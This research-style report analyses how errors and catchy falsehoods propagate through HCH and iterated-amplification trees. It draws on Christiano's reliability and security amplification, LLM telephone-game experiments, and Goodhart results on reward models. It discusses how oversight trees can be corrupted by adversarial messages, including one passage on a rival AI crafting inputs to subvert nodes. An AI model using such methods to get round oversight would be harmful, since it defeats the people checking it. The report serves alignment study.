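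### A tree that mostly checks itself

Collman's tree would look more like a scientific field than an office. The root would pass a complex question unaltered to many teams rather than split it, because a bad split at the top would spoil everything below. Some teams would try different approaches, others would summarise and criticise that work, and others would judge which approaches looked promising. Most attempts would fail. Nodes would also ask about ambiguity at every step, using references back to their parents to find out what a question was for.

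Suppose ten teams each receive the whole choice between transit designs A and B, and one team's answer opens with the town that went bankrupt over its trams. In the basic tree, the story could spread if a parent who had seen little else accepted it. Here nine other teams have reached their own answers without it, and a critic can ask why they didn't need it. This protects well against a message that turns up rarely, but much less well if the other nine teams find the story just as striking when they hear it.

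If such a tree can't solve a problem, Collman sees no strong reason to expect a wrong or misaligned answer rather than an admission that it can't answer, with some suggestions about what to try instead. He doesn't claim that the tree could solve every problem.

Collman also distinguished the unlimited tree from anything people could train. Wentworth might have meant that even a tree devoted to robustness would go wrong, or that a trained approximation could not be both robust and efficient enough to compete. Collman found the second claim much more plausible, so he thought the comparison with bureaucracies counted more against iterated amplification than against HCH.

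The extra work depends on how the checking enters the system. If designers run every subquestion three times in a tree ten levels deep, the extra runs multiply at each level, and the bottom level does 3¹⁰, or nearly 60,000, times as much work. In iterated amplification, the model learns to imitate the checked answers after each round, so the next round starts from a model already trained on them. As Collman pointed out, H's time then grows only by a constant factor, although the imitation has problems of its own. But he conceded that most of what he would first try in HCH, such as setting up whole research communities, is too elaborate for a training scheme. This matters because only the trained version could be built.

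### Making rare failures rarer

In October 2016, Christiano proposed two procedures for a trainable system. The first, reliability amplification, deals with agents that occasionally go wrong. Splitting a question among several helpers makes failure more likely. Suppose an answer depends on ten helpers, each with a 1% chance of failing badly, and a single failure spoils the answer. The answer will then be bad almost 10% of the time. If the questions are split the same way for two more levels, failure is nearly certain.

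Christiano treats an unreliable agent as one that is well-behaved with probability 1 − ε and hostile with probability ε. His remedy is to run three agents instead of one. They discuss the question, each proposes an answer, and each votes for every proposal it approves of. The system then picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If ε is 1%, two or more of the three agents are hostile only about 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is hostile about 3% of the time, and the vote has to deal with that case. Let p be the chance that the hostile agent's proposal wins. For small ε, the failure rate after the vote is about

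3εp + 3ε².

If the good agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, p is one third and the vote doesn't reduce failures. If p is a tenth, the failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.33%, and repeating the procedure lowers it further.

For an ordinary blunder, p is probably small. Wentworth's urgent warning is a harder case, because his argument assumes that H tends to forward such warnings. If the other two copies find the warning more persuasive than their own answers, p may rise above one third, and voting then does harm. At p = 1/2, the failure rate rises to about 1.5%.

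The vote is also a round of selection. The tree in the earlier example produced about 1,100 urgent warnings, and with p at a tenth, voting would leave about 330 that other copies of H had found convincing. If the copies approved these because the evidence was good, the root is better off. Otherwise, the vote has mostly removed less convincing warnings that would have lost to more convincing ones further up the tree anyway. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts something similar when AI systems do alignment research. Because training optimises their work for human approval, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

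Christiano stated several limits of the method. When a reader asked whether it needs the agents to fail independently, he said it does, and noted that a well-behaved agent, as he defined it, behaves well on every input. The method therefore does not cover a habit that all copies share, such as leaving out contrary evidence.

The agents must also be able to agree. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. If agents with different good answers can't recognise each other's as good, no vote can push the failure rate below 1%. A catchy bad answer might win more often than that, since copies who pick different good answers may still all remember the same story.

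Voting takes time away from thinking, so it costs some ability. Say a round of splitting adds Δ′ to the system's ability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a round of voting subtracts Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Alternating the two gives a net gain in both ability and reliability if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

With ten helpers and p = 0.1, each split raises the failure rate about tenfold and each vote lowers it a little over threefold, so every split needs about two votes to offset it. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that a real system could meet the condition.

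### Messages that fool every copy

Voting doesn't help against an argument that works on every copy. Christiano designed his second procedure, security amplification, for such arguments. As he explains in a later post, *universality and security amplification*, the procedure tries to build a group that is harder to corrupt than any of its members, and it must do so without anyone first discovering the members' weaknesses.

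The main idea is to limit what each node reads. In the version Christiano called meta-execution, no node sees a whole message. One node may hold a single word and answer questions about it. Another may know only that the sentence says some thing has some property, and can ask other nodes what the thing and the property are. Christiano's first example is an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". The group could work out the meaning of a sentence containing that phrase without any member reading those words together.

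Christiano's example of an argument that convinces people more than it should is a closer match to memes. Separating the words doesn't help with this, because somebody eventually has to judge the argument. He suggests judging it in outline, so that a node checks whether conclusion x follows from premises a and b, where each letter is a reference the node doesn't have to open. A node checking the tram story might learn only that someone offers one town's bankruptcy as evidence about what usually happens to towns with trams. That is plainly weak evidence, and the node never sees the details that made the story memorable.

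So limits on reading should help when a message appeals because of how it is told, but less when it appeals because it fits what H already believes. Christiano considered an argument that convinces a reader and keeps convincing them when they look at an outline of their own reasoning, and at every further level of outline. However many rounds were added, corrupting the group would be no harder than finding such an argument. He struggled to think of one that was plainly wrong, and wasn't sure it would be right to call one "unreasonably" convincing. A false assumption that H never questions seems a more ordinary candidate for something that stays convincing at every level.

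Limits on reading may also make the missing caveat harder to catch. A node that sees only the outline of a cost estimate can't notice that the helper left out the sixth project. Collman's checks give nodes more context and Christiano's give them less, so a designer who wants both kinds of protection has to decide how much each node should see.

Christiano also tried to say when splitting makes a question safer. He imagines drawing questions at random by a mixture of methods, one of which, used half the time, is to draw a question and then take one of the subquestions that arise in answering it. If μ(Q) is the chance of drawing question Q, its complexity is

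k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

which makes strange, contrived questions complex. He hopes that the simplest question able to corrupt a person is more complex than the basic questions at which splitting stops. The group could then break any dangerous question into safe pieces.

For this to work, a subquestion must be simpler than the question it came from, and it will be if many other questions could have led to it. "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. If every question has N subquestions, the condition holds when the original question accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions that could have produced the subquestion. With 16 subquestions that is one in 32, so each subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about its source. Christiano was sure this was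 not the right definition of complexity and expected to find a better one.

To check that basic questions are safe, he proposed searching for bad ones. A person who writes a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. He guessed that a search with some selection pressure would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random drawing, which would make it feasible to test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions include an attack. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰.

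Those figures are worrying given the size of the trees. The tree cousin_it described has about 10⁹ nodes, and Shah's has about 10³⁰. The comparison is rough because nodes don't receive random questions, and many would receive the same ones. But if one random question in 10¹² could corrupt a person, Christiano's search would probably miss it, while a tree of 10³⁰ nodes would encounter such questions constantly. Christiano accepted that a large computation may run into a harmful phrase by chance, and hoped that voting could deal with this as long as nobody could make it happen reliably. Voting does seem able to handle a phrase that only disables its reader, but a reader convinced by a bad argument will repeat it in the discussion before the vote.

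Christiano listed selection pressure on the patterns that spread through a group as one reason that cooperative people might still misbehave collectively. He warned that those patterns might come to pursue ends of their own. He thought that applying both procedures to whole groups would probably solve this, but said that tools for analysing the problem were missing and that he still found it confusing.

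Limiting what nodes read makes the system less capable. If no translator sees a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the system may retain no French at all and only advise consulting a dictionary. Christiano was willing to lose such skills if enough copies of the restricted person could still reason their way to good answers with outside help, but he left open whether they could. Combining the parts may also introduce errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that a safety assessment can be catastrophically flawed, even if every piece of evidence in it is correct, when the people combining the pieces misjudge how they are correlated.

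People can test meta-execution with few resources by acting as the nodes themselves. Christiano suggested picking a simple idea and seeing whether a person could make decisions this way without ever encountering it, even when someone designed the inputs to bring it up. This would directly test whether the method can keep a meme out. He had experimented with meta-execution in a programming project for part of a summer, which left him significantly more optimistic. He later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution on its own clearly can't work, though he still found the basic approach plausible. A reader later asked what had happened to these ideas, having found only one passing mention of them on LessWrong in three years. Someone replied that they sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

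### Judgement that nobody can delegate

Wentworth replied to Collman that more labour can't supply every kind of judgement. Someone who knows too little about a field to tell real expertise from "prestigious fakery" probably also knows too little to identify someone who can. Hiring a judge of experts doesn't solve this, because choosing the judge raises the same problem. Wentworth thinks this limits what HCH can do, however much time it has.

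Say the root receives two estimates of what design A will cost. One is confident and makes a striking comparison to a famous failed tramline, and the other is cautious and full of qualifications. The root can't judge either, so it asks another helper, who prefers the confident estimate and fluently explains why. Unless the root can judge that explanation, it must accept or reject it on its appeal too. This part of Wentworth's case bears most directly on memes because it explains why appeal might decide which message the root accepts, even when the root badly wants the truth.

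The argument that memetic selection crowds out true ideas is strongest for questions that depend on a feel for a whole field. It is weaker when an expert can break a conclusion into steps that a newcomer can check, as with arithmetic or a written proof. Proposals for recursive oversight rely on most important questions being checkable in this way, or on helpers being able to make them so. Experiments can test whether critics can expose a fake to a judge who lacks the expertise.

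Wentworth also objected to forwarding the question unaltered, because a question written in English is already an imperfect substitute for what the person wants to know. He said that in his own research he has to take care not to solve the problem as he wrote it down instead of the one he had in mind. Software companies make this mistake all the time, even when the boss explains the whole job. Collman's references to parents would let helpers ask what the root meant, but only the root knows, and it may not notice that an answer has missed the point. Like the triple-counted YouTube views, this is a misunderstanding, not the spread of a catchy idea.

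### The list nobody has written

Collman's 99% also depends on H, who has to decide that the tree should spend its time on robustness and know how to direct that effort for it to be useful. Wentworth complained that defenders of HCH answer each new problem by saying that the humans can just deal with it. If they say this about enough problems, there must be "some giant unstated list" of things H has to do for the scheme to work. He wanted the whole list in advance so that people could evaluate the plan, because humans don't reliably ask all the right questions as they go.

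Wentworth also rejected the suggestion that H could start by asking many copies of HCH what the questions are. Those copies would face the same problem and might ask further copies. The chain has to end with a person who writes a list of questions, and he saw no reason to expect that list to be complete.

Collman replied that of course there is a giant unstated list of requirements, and "that's why we're putting H into the system". Anyone who could write down every requirement probably wouldn't need H. Designers can specify and check some requirements, but even with a full list they would only be guessing that H met it. He thought people had found a remedy for each problem raised so far, and he was "pretty confident" that a hand-picked H would find the same remedy or a better one, given a couple of weeks and access to its own HCH. He didn't think anyone relying on human judgement could honestly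 claim more than that.

Wentworth said that this was roughly the crux. He thought that if the team couldn't work out what it needed to do beforehand, access to HCH wouldn't help, because watching a scheme run doesn't reveal which questions are missing from it. Someone who already knew a missing question could notice its absence, but wouldn't need the scheme to find it. Collman was unsure whether a capable team would catch everything, and also whether it faced an adversary. If it didn't, he thought a fixed level of skill might be enough, though he agreed that a truly adversarial situation would be harder.

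Wentworth admitted that his argument applies equally to a person's own reasoning, where nobody can do better. He therefore preferred a simulated long reflection, in which a system imitates people working on the problem much as they do now but for far longer. If the imitation is accurate, it should do at least as well as those people would. HCH replaces their long effort with many short ones, and he saw no general way to tell from its operation whether this had made it miss something.

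He is probably too pessimistic about omissions that only some copies make. If one of Collman's teams asks about soil conditions and nine don't, the difference between their answers gives the root a reason to look into soil, even if it hadn't thought to before. But the root gets no such signal about a question that no team asks, or about a false claim that every team considers too obvious to check.

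## The case that the danger lies in stable patterns of thought

A claim that every copy of H finds obvious can reach the root without competition, because each node that receives it would have written much the same thing. Charlie Steiner, who has written about HCH on LessWrong, attributes some of the tree's likely failures to such patterns. He calls them attractors, a term from the mathematics of systems that change step by step. An attractor here is a small set of messages such that a person who receives one replies with another from the same set. In Steiner's example, if reading very sad text makes H write very sad text, the next copy of H will do the same.

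### Why a pattern has to repair itself

The definition exactly fits questions going down the tree. Each node sees one question and writes a first question of its own before any answers come back. If H always responds to a question about malaria vaccines by asking about malaria drugs, and vice versa, the chain never ends, so designers need a rule to stop it.

The definition fits answers going up only loosely, because a parent reads several answers and also knows what it asked. Steiner therefore speaks of probable attractors, which survive each step with high probability but may eventually die out. If each parent independently has a 90% chance of continuing a pattern, the pattern has about a 35% chance of surviving ten levels. At 99% per parent, that chance rises to about 90%.

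Each parent puts what it has read into its own words, so a pattern that works only when copied exactly will soon break. Steiner therefore thinks flashing lights that brainwash viewers into passing them on would make a terrible attractor. If one viewer gets the timing slightly wrong, the next is not brainwashed, and nothing in ordinary thinking would correct the timing. Sad text is more robust, because someone who reads a slightly less sad version may still feel sad enough to restore what was lost. Steiner expects the strongest attractors to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature.

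One possible attractor is a way of framing a problem. A node that is asked the transit question in terms of financial risk will probably answer in those terms, and so will its parent, though either could as easily have started from travel times. Steiner also suggests moods, writing styles, funny jokes, seductive conspiracy theories, and convincing arguments for working on something else, which would include Wentworth's urgent warning. Most of these are harmless in themselves, but an attractor lasts because of how people's minds work, whether or not its reasoning is good, so Steiner expects answers to get worse as attractors take over.

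A careful H might worry about being stuck in one way of thinking and ask the tree for arguments that could change H's mind. Steiner thinks the root would then receive attractors rather than the truth. He concludes that HCH depends a good deal on luck when it answers philosophical questions.

### Attractors need no adversary

An adversarial input is one that makes a system fail, such as a photograph that a program misidentifies because a few pixels were altered. Someone usually has to search for such an input. Christiano's security amplification treats dangerous messages roughly as adversarial inputs. Steiner thinks the comparison is somewhat misleading. Adversarial inputs are almost impossible to eliminate, but a system probably won't encounter one unless a powerful adversary is looking for them. Attractors arise without an adversary because ordinary habits of thought lead people to them,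 but a change in the setup is more likely to remove them than to remove adversarial inputs.

He made this point in reply to an essay about adversarial questions in HCH. Its author had been imagining text equivalents of lights that cause seizures, and agreed that these would matter less so long as nothing inside the tree became an adversary. Another commenter asked about adversaries outside the tree, such as a rival AI that could search for a harmless-looking message that leads some node to ask a dangerous question. The author had assumed that no such rival could reach HCH. That assumption is doubtful for a tree that looks things up, as the construction helper does when it reads about comparable projects.

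A rare harmful input becomes more likely to turn up as a tree gains nodes, whereas an attractor takes hold as messages pass through more levels. Making failures rarer would do little to stop an attractor, because the nodes that pass it on are behaving normally.

Some informal examples come from language models. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes the patterns that copies of a model settle into when they talk to each other, without anyone trying to trick them.

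One reader of Steiner's post argued that human research must have the same attractors, so a reliable imitation of researchers would do no worse than the researchers. Steiner agreed that a person's thinking over time has attractors too, but replied that all the nodes in HCH share one psychology and pass far less information to each other than a person passes to their own future self. The reader thought that longer working periods and a group of people in place of one H could deal with these problems. The root could ask for the most useful thoughts after a million rounds, with each copy studying the previous answer and trying to improve it, but this would give ideas many chances to get distorted as they passed from copy to copy.

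### Copying a message and rebuilding it

*Enquire within* (Heyes, 2018) describes two schools of research on cultural change that disagree about what happens when an idea passes from one person to another. The California school holds that people copy ideas faithfully enough for selection to work on them roughly as it works on genes. The Paris school, which follows the anthropologist Dan Sperber, holds that people mostly reconstruct an idea from what they hear and what they already think. If many people change an idea in the same direction, it moves towards a form that is easy to think. The Paris school calls this cultural attraction, and it can happen without competition between ideas.

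The difference shows if a report on trams passes through five people who each rewrite it:

1. Five of the six tramlines lost money, mostly small sums. One of those towns, which had also borrowed for a stadium, went bankrupt.
2. Five of the six tramlines lost money, and one of the towns went bankrupt after borrowing heavily.
3. Most of the tramlines lost money, and one bankrupted its town.
4. Tramlines usually lose money and can bankrupt a town.
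5. A tramline could bankrupt the city.

Now suppose the same five people copy word for word, but each has room for only one message. The second person passes on the careful report. The third also receives "A tramline could bankrupt the city" from another helper and passes that on instead, and the last two copy it. The fifth person ends up with the same sentence as before, but this time somebody wrote it near the bottom of the tree and the third person preferred it to a better report. In the first chain, nobody chose between messages or set out to claim that trams bankrupt cities.

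The remedies are different too. In the copying chain, designers need to change what the third person prefers, perhaps by requiring evidence with every message or by paying for a check. That doesn't help the rewriting chain, where each person faithfully gives the gist of what they read. If a critic restores the stadium at the third step, the fourth person may well drop it again. It would help more to let the fifth person read the first report, as Ought's references allow, or to make everyone quote the figures exactly. But exact quotation also preserves a catchy falsehood, so fixing only the rewriting in a tree could strengthen selection.

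Language models benefit from going back to the source. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small games with hidden rules. Eight agents each played one life and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough to state all the rules. With all six models, the chain learned less than a single agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from that history was lost when agents relied on notes. When the writer of each note could also read the full record of earlier lives, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss on the games where it was largest. Telling writers to record their evidence or keep a ledger changed little. Liu concludes that most of the loss comes from summarising summaries. Nodes in HCH constantly summarise summaries, and going back to the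 record would use up some of the labour the tree is meant to save.

Heyes thinks the Paris school is right that copying preserves more than reconstruction, but wrong that copying is rare. She also objects that both schools identify copying by how closely the result resembles the original, which makes it circular to explain the resemblance by copying. She would instead separate the two by how the mind takes in the information. Copying is fast and involuntary, and reconstruction is slow and deliberate. A node in HCH deliberately works out what a helper's answer means for its own question, but may also pick up the helper's tone or framing without noticing. One answer could therefore undergo both processes, so it seems a mistake to ask which of them would operate in HCH.

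### What long chains do to a text

Psychologists have run chains of this kind with people since the 1930s. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) mentions experiments in which chains of people developed structured languages and arrived at colour-naming systems that are common across cultures. Other research has found that stories become simpler and more alike as people retell them, and that people leave out doubts and sources.

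In an early study of language models, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield (2023) found that the models shared several human preferences about what information to keep, including preferences for information about threats and for negative over positive information. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) then measured attractors directly in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They gave six models 20 texts written by people and told them to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each output became the next input, for 50 steps. They ran every combination of model, text and instruction five times, for a total of 1,800 chains, and scored the texts for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

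To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score:

final = I + s × initial.

If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the process leads to the value I / (1 − s), and the attractor's strength is 1 − s. For example, if I is 8 and s is 0.2 for difficulty, a text that starts at 20 ends at 12 and one that starts at 5 ends at 9, so both move toward 10.

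Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Among the properties, attraction was strongest for toxicity. Among the tasks, it was weakest when models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, and strongest when they could continue it as they liked. The attractors also depended on the setup, as Steiner expected. For example, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

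However, this definition would assign a full-strength attractor (s = 0) to a chain whose final score was unrelated to its initial score, even if its outputs were scattered widely. The spread of the results is better evidence of an attractor. Toxicity scores quickly concentrated in a narrow peak near zero, which looks like a real attractor, but positivity scores split into two peaks in both Llama 3 models. None of the four properties measures whether a text is true.

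Ghafouri and Ferrara came closer to that in *Lost Before Translation* (2026). They used chains of 100 steps, ran each one 100 times, and told every copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts of what it had received. One text was a 195-word news story about a plan to renovate libraries, with 26 details to track. On average 8.8 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but hedges, such as a councilman's remark that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step. Much of the missing caveat problem could therefore appear even in a shallow tree, at least if its nodes summarised as this model did.

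In another test, ten texts about artificial sweeteners gave the same facts with different degrees of certainty. On a ten-point scale, they started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all finished near 4.4. This is a clear attractor, so a reader of the final versions learns almost nothing about how sure the original writer was. The change may not have made the texts worse, however, because one level of certainty may have suited the facts they shared. The experiment didn't establish what that level was.

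Ghafouri and Ferrara ran the emotional version of telephone that Steiner had wondered if anyone had data on, using posts about a change of job. On a seven-point scale of intensity, the most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65, and the next most intense from 5.05 to 1.50. Very sad text would probably become less sad in such a chain, and an urgent warning might lose its urgency. The kind of emotion lasted better than its strength. After 100 steps, 96% of anxious posts still read as mainly anxious. But this depended on the instructions. When the model was also told to share the text with a human reader, the share fell to 27%, and more than half of the posts read as hopeful.

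Competition between arguments also mattered. Ghafouri and Ferrara put four arguments about a policy into one text. Two were strong, meaning people find them persuasive and readily think of them. On average, the final text kept 25% of the content of a strong argument and 14% of a weak one. When each argument was passed on alone, the gap was small for one policy and slightly reversed for the other. This suggests that arguments were selected for their appeal, which rewriting alone would not explain. But the evidence that competition does more damage to weak arguments comes from only eight arguments, and the effect could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The strong arguments may also have been better arguments.

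The person at the root reads text that has been summarized many times. In follow-up surveys of about 200 people per kind of text, readers found the versions that had been through the chain more credible and polished, but remembered fewer facts from them.

### When each model learns from the last

The model in those chains never changed. But iterated amplification trains each new model on answers the previous one helped produce, so a bias could also grow through learning. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues) analyses this as iterated learning, in which each learner learns only from the one before it.

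Every learner starts with the same prior, P₀(h), which is how probable it considers each hypothesis h before seeing any evidence. It reads examples from the previous learner, updates, settles on the most probable hypothesis and writes new examples that fit it. The next learner starts again from P₀ and sees only those examples. After many rounds, belief concentrates on the single hypothesis

h* = argmax P₀(h), for h in H_eff,

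where H_eff is the set of hypotheses that pass whatever checks the learners apply. The chain ends at whatever the learners found most plausible to begin with, among the ideas that the checks allow.

The reason is easiest to see when messages carry little evidence. Suppose H thinks there is a two-thirds chance that trams usually lose money. One copy concludes that they don't and writes a report, but such reports are right only 60% of the time. The next copy reads it and still puts the chance that trams usually lose money at 57%, so it reports that they do, and the correction is lost. If reports were right 80% of the time, the next copy's estimate would fall to 33% and it would change its mind.

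*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) summarises an earlier analysis with a milder result. In that analysis, the chain converges on the prior as a whole, so about two-thirds of long chains would end with the claim that trams lose money, compared with all of them for the learners that Ren and colleagues describe.

Ren and colleagues tested the theory on a causal puzzle with five objects and 243 possible hypotheses, and found the convergence it predicts. In a looser task, models made up phrases to fit an acronym and favoured short, common words. This bias grew over the rounds, and it grew more when the models trained on the results than when they only read them, which is a bad sign for iterated amplification. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) finds that even passing 50,000 passages from one generation of models to the next only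 slows the growth of this bias.

Ren and colleagues recommend identifying the bias and designing a filter to remove hypotheses that express it. This worked for word length, which is easy to measure.

### Chains have no branches

HCH's tree structure might protect it, because a parent can compare several answers. Most of these experiments lack that feature. Perez and colleagues point out that their chains are linear, while real communication runs through networks. Comparing answers helps with distortions that differ from helper to helper, but not with those that all the helpers share, as with Collman's ten teams.

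Branching also leaves less room for each message, because a parent with ten answers has to fit them all into one reply, whereas a node in a chain shortens only one text. Caveats might therefore disappear faster than they did in the library story. The closest these experiments come to this is the test with four competing arguments, in which one model shortened one text. It had no separate answers to compare and no way to send questions back about the arguments it was about to drop.

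## When passing answers upward favours catchy falsehoods

Branching could help or hurt a false answer on its way up the tree, and Wentworth's example has no numbers to show which. The three small models below are illustrations invented for this report, not results from the literature. They leave out almost everything about how people reason, but they show what memetic selection needs to work.

### An unrequested warning

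The first model follows Wentworth's urgent warning. Each node has b helpers. A node that holds a false warning, whether it wrote the warning or got it from a helper, passes it to its parent with probability r. If x is the chance that a node at one level holds such a warning, then the chance at the next level up is

x′ = 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − rx)^b,

where ε is the chance that a node thinks of a new warning by itself. While warnings are rare, x′ is close to ε + brx, so each level multiplies their share by br. They spread if br is greater than 1, and otherwise fade about as fast as nodes invent new ones.

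With ten helpers per node, the threshold is r = 0.1. Suppose one node in a thousand comes up with a new false alarm. If H passes on about one warning in twelve (r = 0.08), the root holds a false alarm at most about 0.5% of the time, however deep the tree is. If H passes on about one in seven (r = 0.15), with everything else unchanged, the chance grows with depth and levels off at about 63%.

Few trees are deep enough to reach 63%. Cousin_it's tree has ten levels, and at r = 0.15 its root would hold a false alarm about 10% of the time. Twenty-one levels would bring the chance to 61%. The number of alarms a tree produces is also a poor guide to how many reach the root. If only one node in a million raises an alarm, the ten-level tree still produces about 1,100 of them, but its root holds one only about 0.01% of the time, because most alarms start at the bottom and nodes would have to pass them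 on nine times in a row. At that alarm rate, r would have to be about 0.44 for the root to hold one more often than not.

A check that catches a share c of the copies changes the threshold to br(1 − c) = 1. At r = 0.15, the check has to catch more than a third of them. If it catches half, the root holds a false alarm at most 0.4% of the time, so even a fairly poor check can work. But the condition applies to each kind of warning separately. Suppose a check catches 90% of all false alarms, and the remaining 10% are of one kind that it never catches. For that kind, br is still 1.5, and in a deep enough tree it still reaches the root 63% of the time.

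Spread also depends on copying fidelity. If a warning stays catchy with probability f each time someone passes it on, it spreads only if brf is greater than 1, so at br = 1.5 it must stay catchy more than two-thirds of the time. This probability would be close to 1 for Steiner's self-repairing patterns and lower for an urgent tone that fades with each retelling, as the emotional posts did in the telephone experiments.

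The model treats each decision to pass a warning on as independent, but copies of one person may make the same decisions. An r of 0.15 could mean that every copy passes on the same 15% of warnings and none of the others. The average would still be 0.15, but br would be 10 for the warnings they pass on. In the ten-level tree with one alarm per million nodes, about 170 alarms would then keep moving up until they met each other.

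A parent may also find a warning more convincing when several helpers send it. Suppose a parent passes on a warning 8% of the time if one helper sends it and 90% of the time if two or more do. If one answer in 10,000 contains a new warning, warnings stay in fewer than one answer in 1,000 at every level. If one answer in 1,000 does, warnings appear in about nine-tenths of answers within twenty levels. So keeping br below 1 stops rare messages from spreading, but a message that is already fairly common may keep spreading.

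### Two rival answers

In the second model every answer is on topic, as with the missing caveat. Each parent receives two answers to its question and keeps one. If a share q of the answers at one level is false, a parent gets one true and one false answer with probability 2q(1 − q). If the false one wins a share w of these mixed pairs, the share of false answers at the next level is

q′ = q + (2w − 1)q(1 − q).

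If the false answer wins w = 60% of its contests, its share q grows by 0.2q(1 − q) per level. Starting from 1%, the share reaches 5% after nine levels and 52% after 25. At w = 50% it does not grow on average, and at 40% it dies out. A true answer that starts in 1% of the nodes and wins 60% of its contests takes over just as fast, which is what the designers of HCH want.

The 50% case is a problem for Wentworth's argument as he stated it. He assumed that a message's appeal doesn't depend on whether it is correct. If that is literally true, false answers win half of the mixed pairs, and the root is wrong as often as a random node at the bottom. Comparing answers would then be wasted work, but falsehoods would not crowd out the truth unless they had some advantage. The hidden evidence he describes gives them one, because an answer without its awkward sixth project looks better than the same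 answer with it.

Having more helpers strengthens the effect of a parent's preference, whether it favours true or false answers. If false answers win 60% of mixed pairs, a parent is 1.5 times as likely to keep the false answer as the true one. If the same ratio holds when a parent chooses one answer out of ten, the false share rises from 1% to about a fifth in nine levels, compared with 5% when the parent chooses between two, and passes half after thirteen.

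The remedy can also take little work. Suppose parents left to themselves choose the false answer 60% of the time, but sometimes run a check that always identifies the true one. Checking one mixed pair in six brings w down to 50%, and checking more makes the falsehoods decline. Dai's free labour could easily supply these checks, but it can't guarantee that they work, or that a parent who receives two false answers notices that anything needs checking.

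Even when parents prefer true answers, copying errors can eliminate them. If parents choose the true answer in 60% of mixed pairs, but turn a share u of the true answers they keep false when rephrasing them, the false share settles at 5u/(1 − u). At u = 2% that is about 10%, and once u reaches one in six no true answers remain. In the library story, each retelling lost half the remaining hedges, so u was one half. At that rate, parents choosing between two answers would eventually lose the hedge even if they always preferred hedged answers. Parents choosing among ten would keep it in about half of all answers, because at least one of the ten would usually still contain it.

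### The most appealing of a billion

Wentworth's claim that the root may read "very-highly-optimized memes" is about extremes, which neither model covers. In a third model, the root receives only the most appealing of N messages. If appeal is normally distributed, that message's expected appeal is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, and it approaches this bound as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates this classical result. For a billion messages, the bound is 6.4 standard deviations and the expected appeal is about 6.1.

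If appeal has a correlation of only 0.3 with accuracy, the winner's accuracy is 0.3 × 6.1, or about 1.8 standard deviations above average. So even when people choose purely by appeal, a huge pool makes the winner more accurate, which is the opposite of what Wentworth feared.

Even so, the winning warning may be too unreliable to act on. Suppose that only one urgent warning in a thousand is true, which on this scale means an accuracy of at least 3.1. The winner would be true about 9% of the time, which is some ninety times as often as a warning picked at random, but a root that acted on it would still usually be acting on a falsehood. If the correlation were 0.6 instead, the winner would be true about three-quarters of the time.

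Under this model, "very-highly-optimized" also seems too strong for a tree that only forwards messages. Wentworth pointed out that the pool of messages grows exponentially with depth, but the winner's appeal grows only with the square root of depth, so making the tree four times as deep doubles it. The winner in Shah's tree of 10³⁰ nodes would have an appeal of about 11.5, less than twice the figure for a billion nodes. The most appealing of the roughly 1,100 warnings in the ten-level tree reaches only about 3.3.

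His phrase fits better if nodes rewrite what they pass on. Suppose each rewriting moves a message's appeal up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A parent who picks the best of ten rewritten messages gains at least 0.77 at every level, so appeal now grows in proportion to depth, just as a breeder can get a bigger dog than any in the original litter. Real rewriting is probably less random than this, and it would reduce the gains where it makes messages blander.

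### When the most appealing messages are no better than average

The 1.8 in the third model also depends on the normal distribution. Suppose a message's appeal is its accuracy plus its charm, where charm is everything that makes it attractive apart from being right. Accuracy is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Charm is usually between 1 and 2, but it has a heavy tail, and the chance that it exceeds x is 1/x³. Across all messages, appeal and accuracy then have a correlation of 0.76, much higher than 0.3. But the most charming of a billion messages has a charm of about 1,000, while the most accurate has an accuracy of about 6. The message with the most appeal is almost certainly on top because of its charm, and on average it is only about 0.004 more accurate than a message picked at random.

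*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The paper models a score as V + X, where V is what one wants and X is an independent error, and considers only cases that score above some threshold. If the error has a heavy enough tail compared with V, the average V falls back to what it would be with no selection as the threshold rises. If extreme errors are rarer than under any exponential distribution, and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without limit.

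Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, programs trained to score text roughly as people would. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test, on random strings of text, was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but they think that independence probably fails in real reward models, and without it light tails are not enough. In one of their counterexamples, very good and very bad items are scored without error, while the scores of middling items have an error with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then nearly always belong to middling items, because a large error is less unusual than an equally large amount of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, constructed a worse case, where errors tend to be large when the true value is small, so selecting for high scores drives the true value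 to its minimum.

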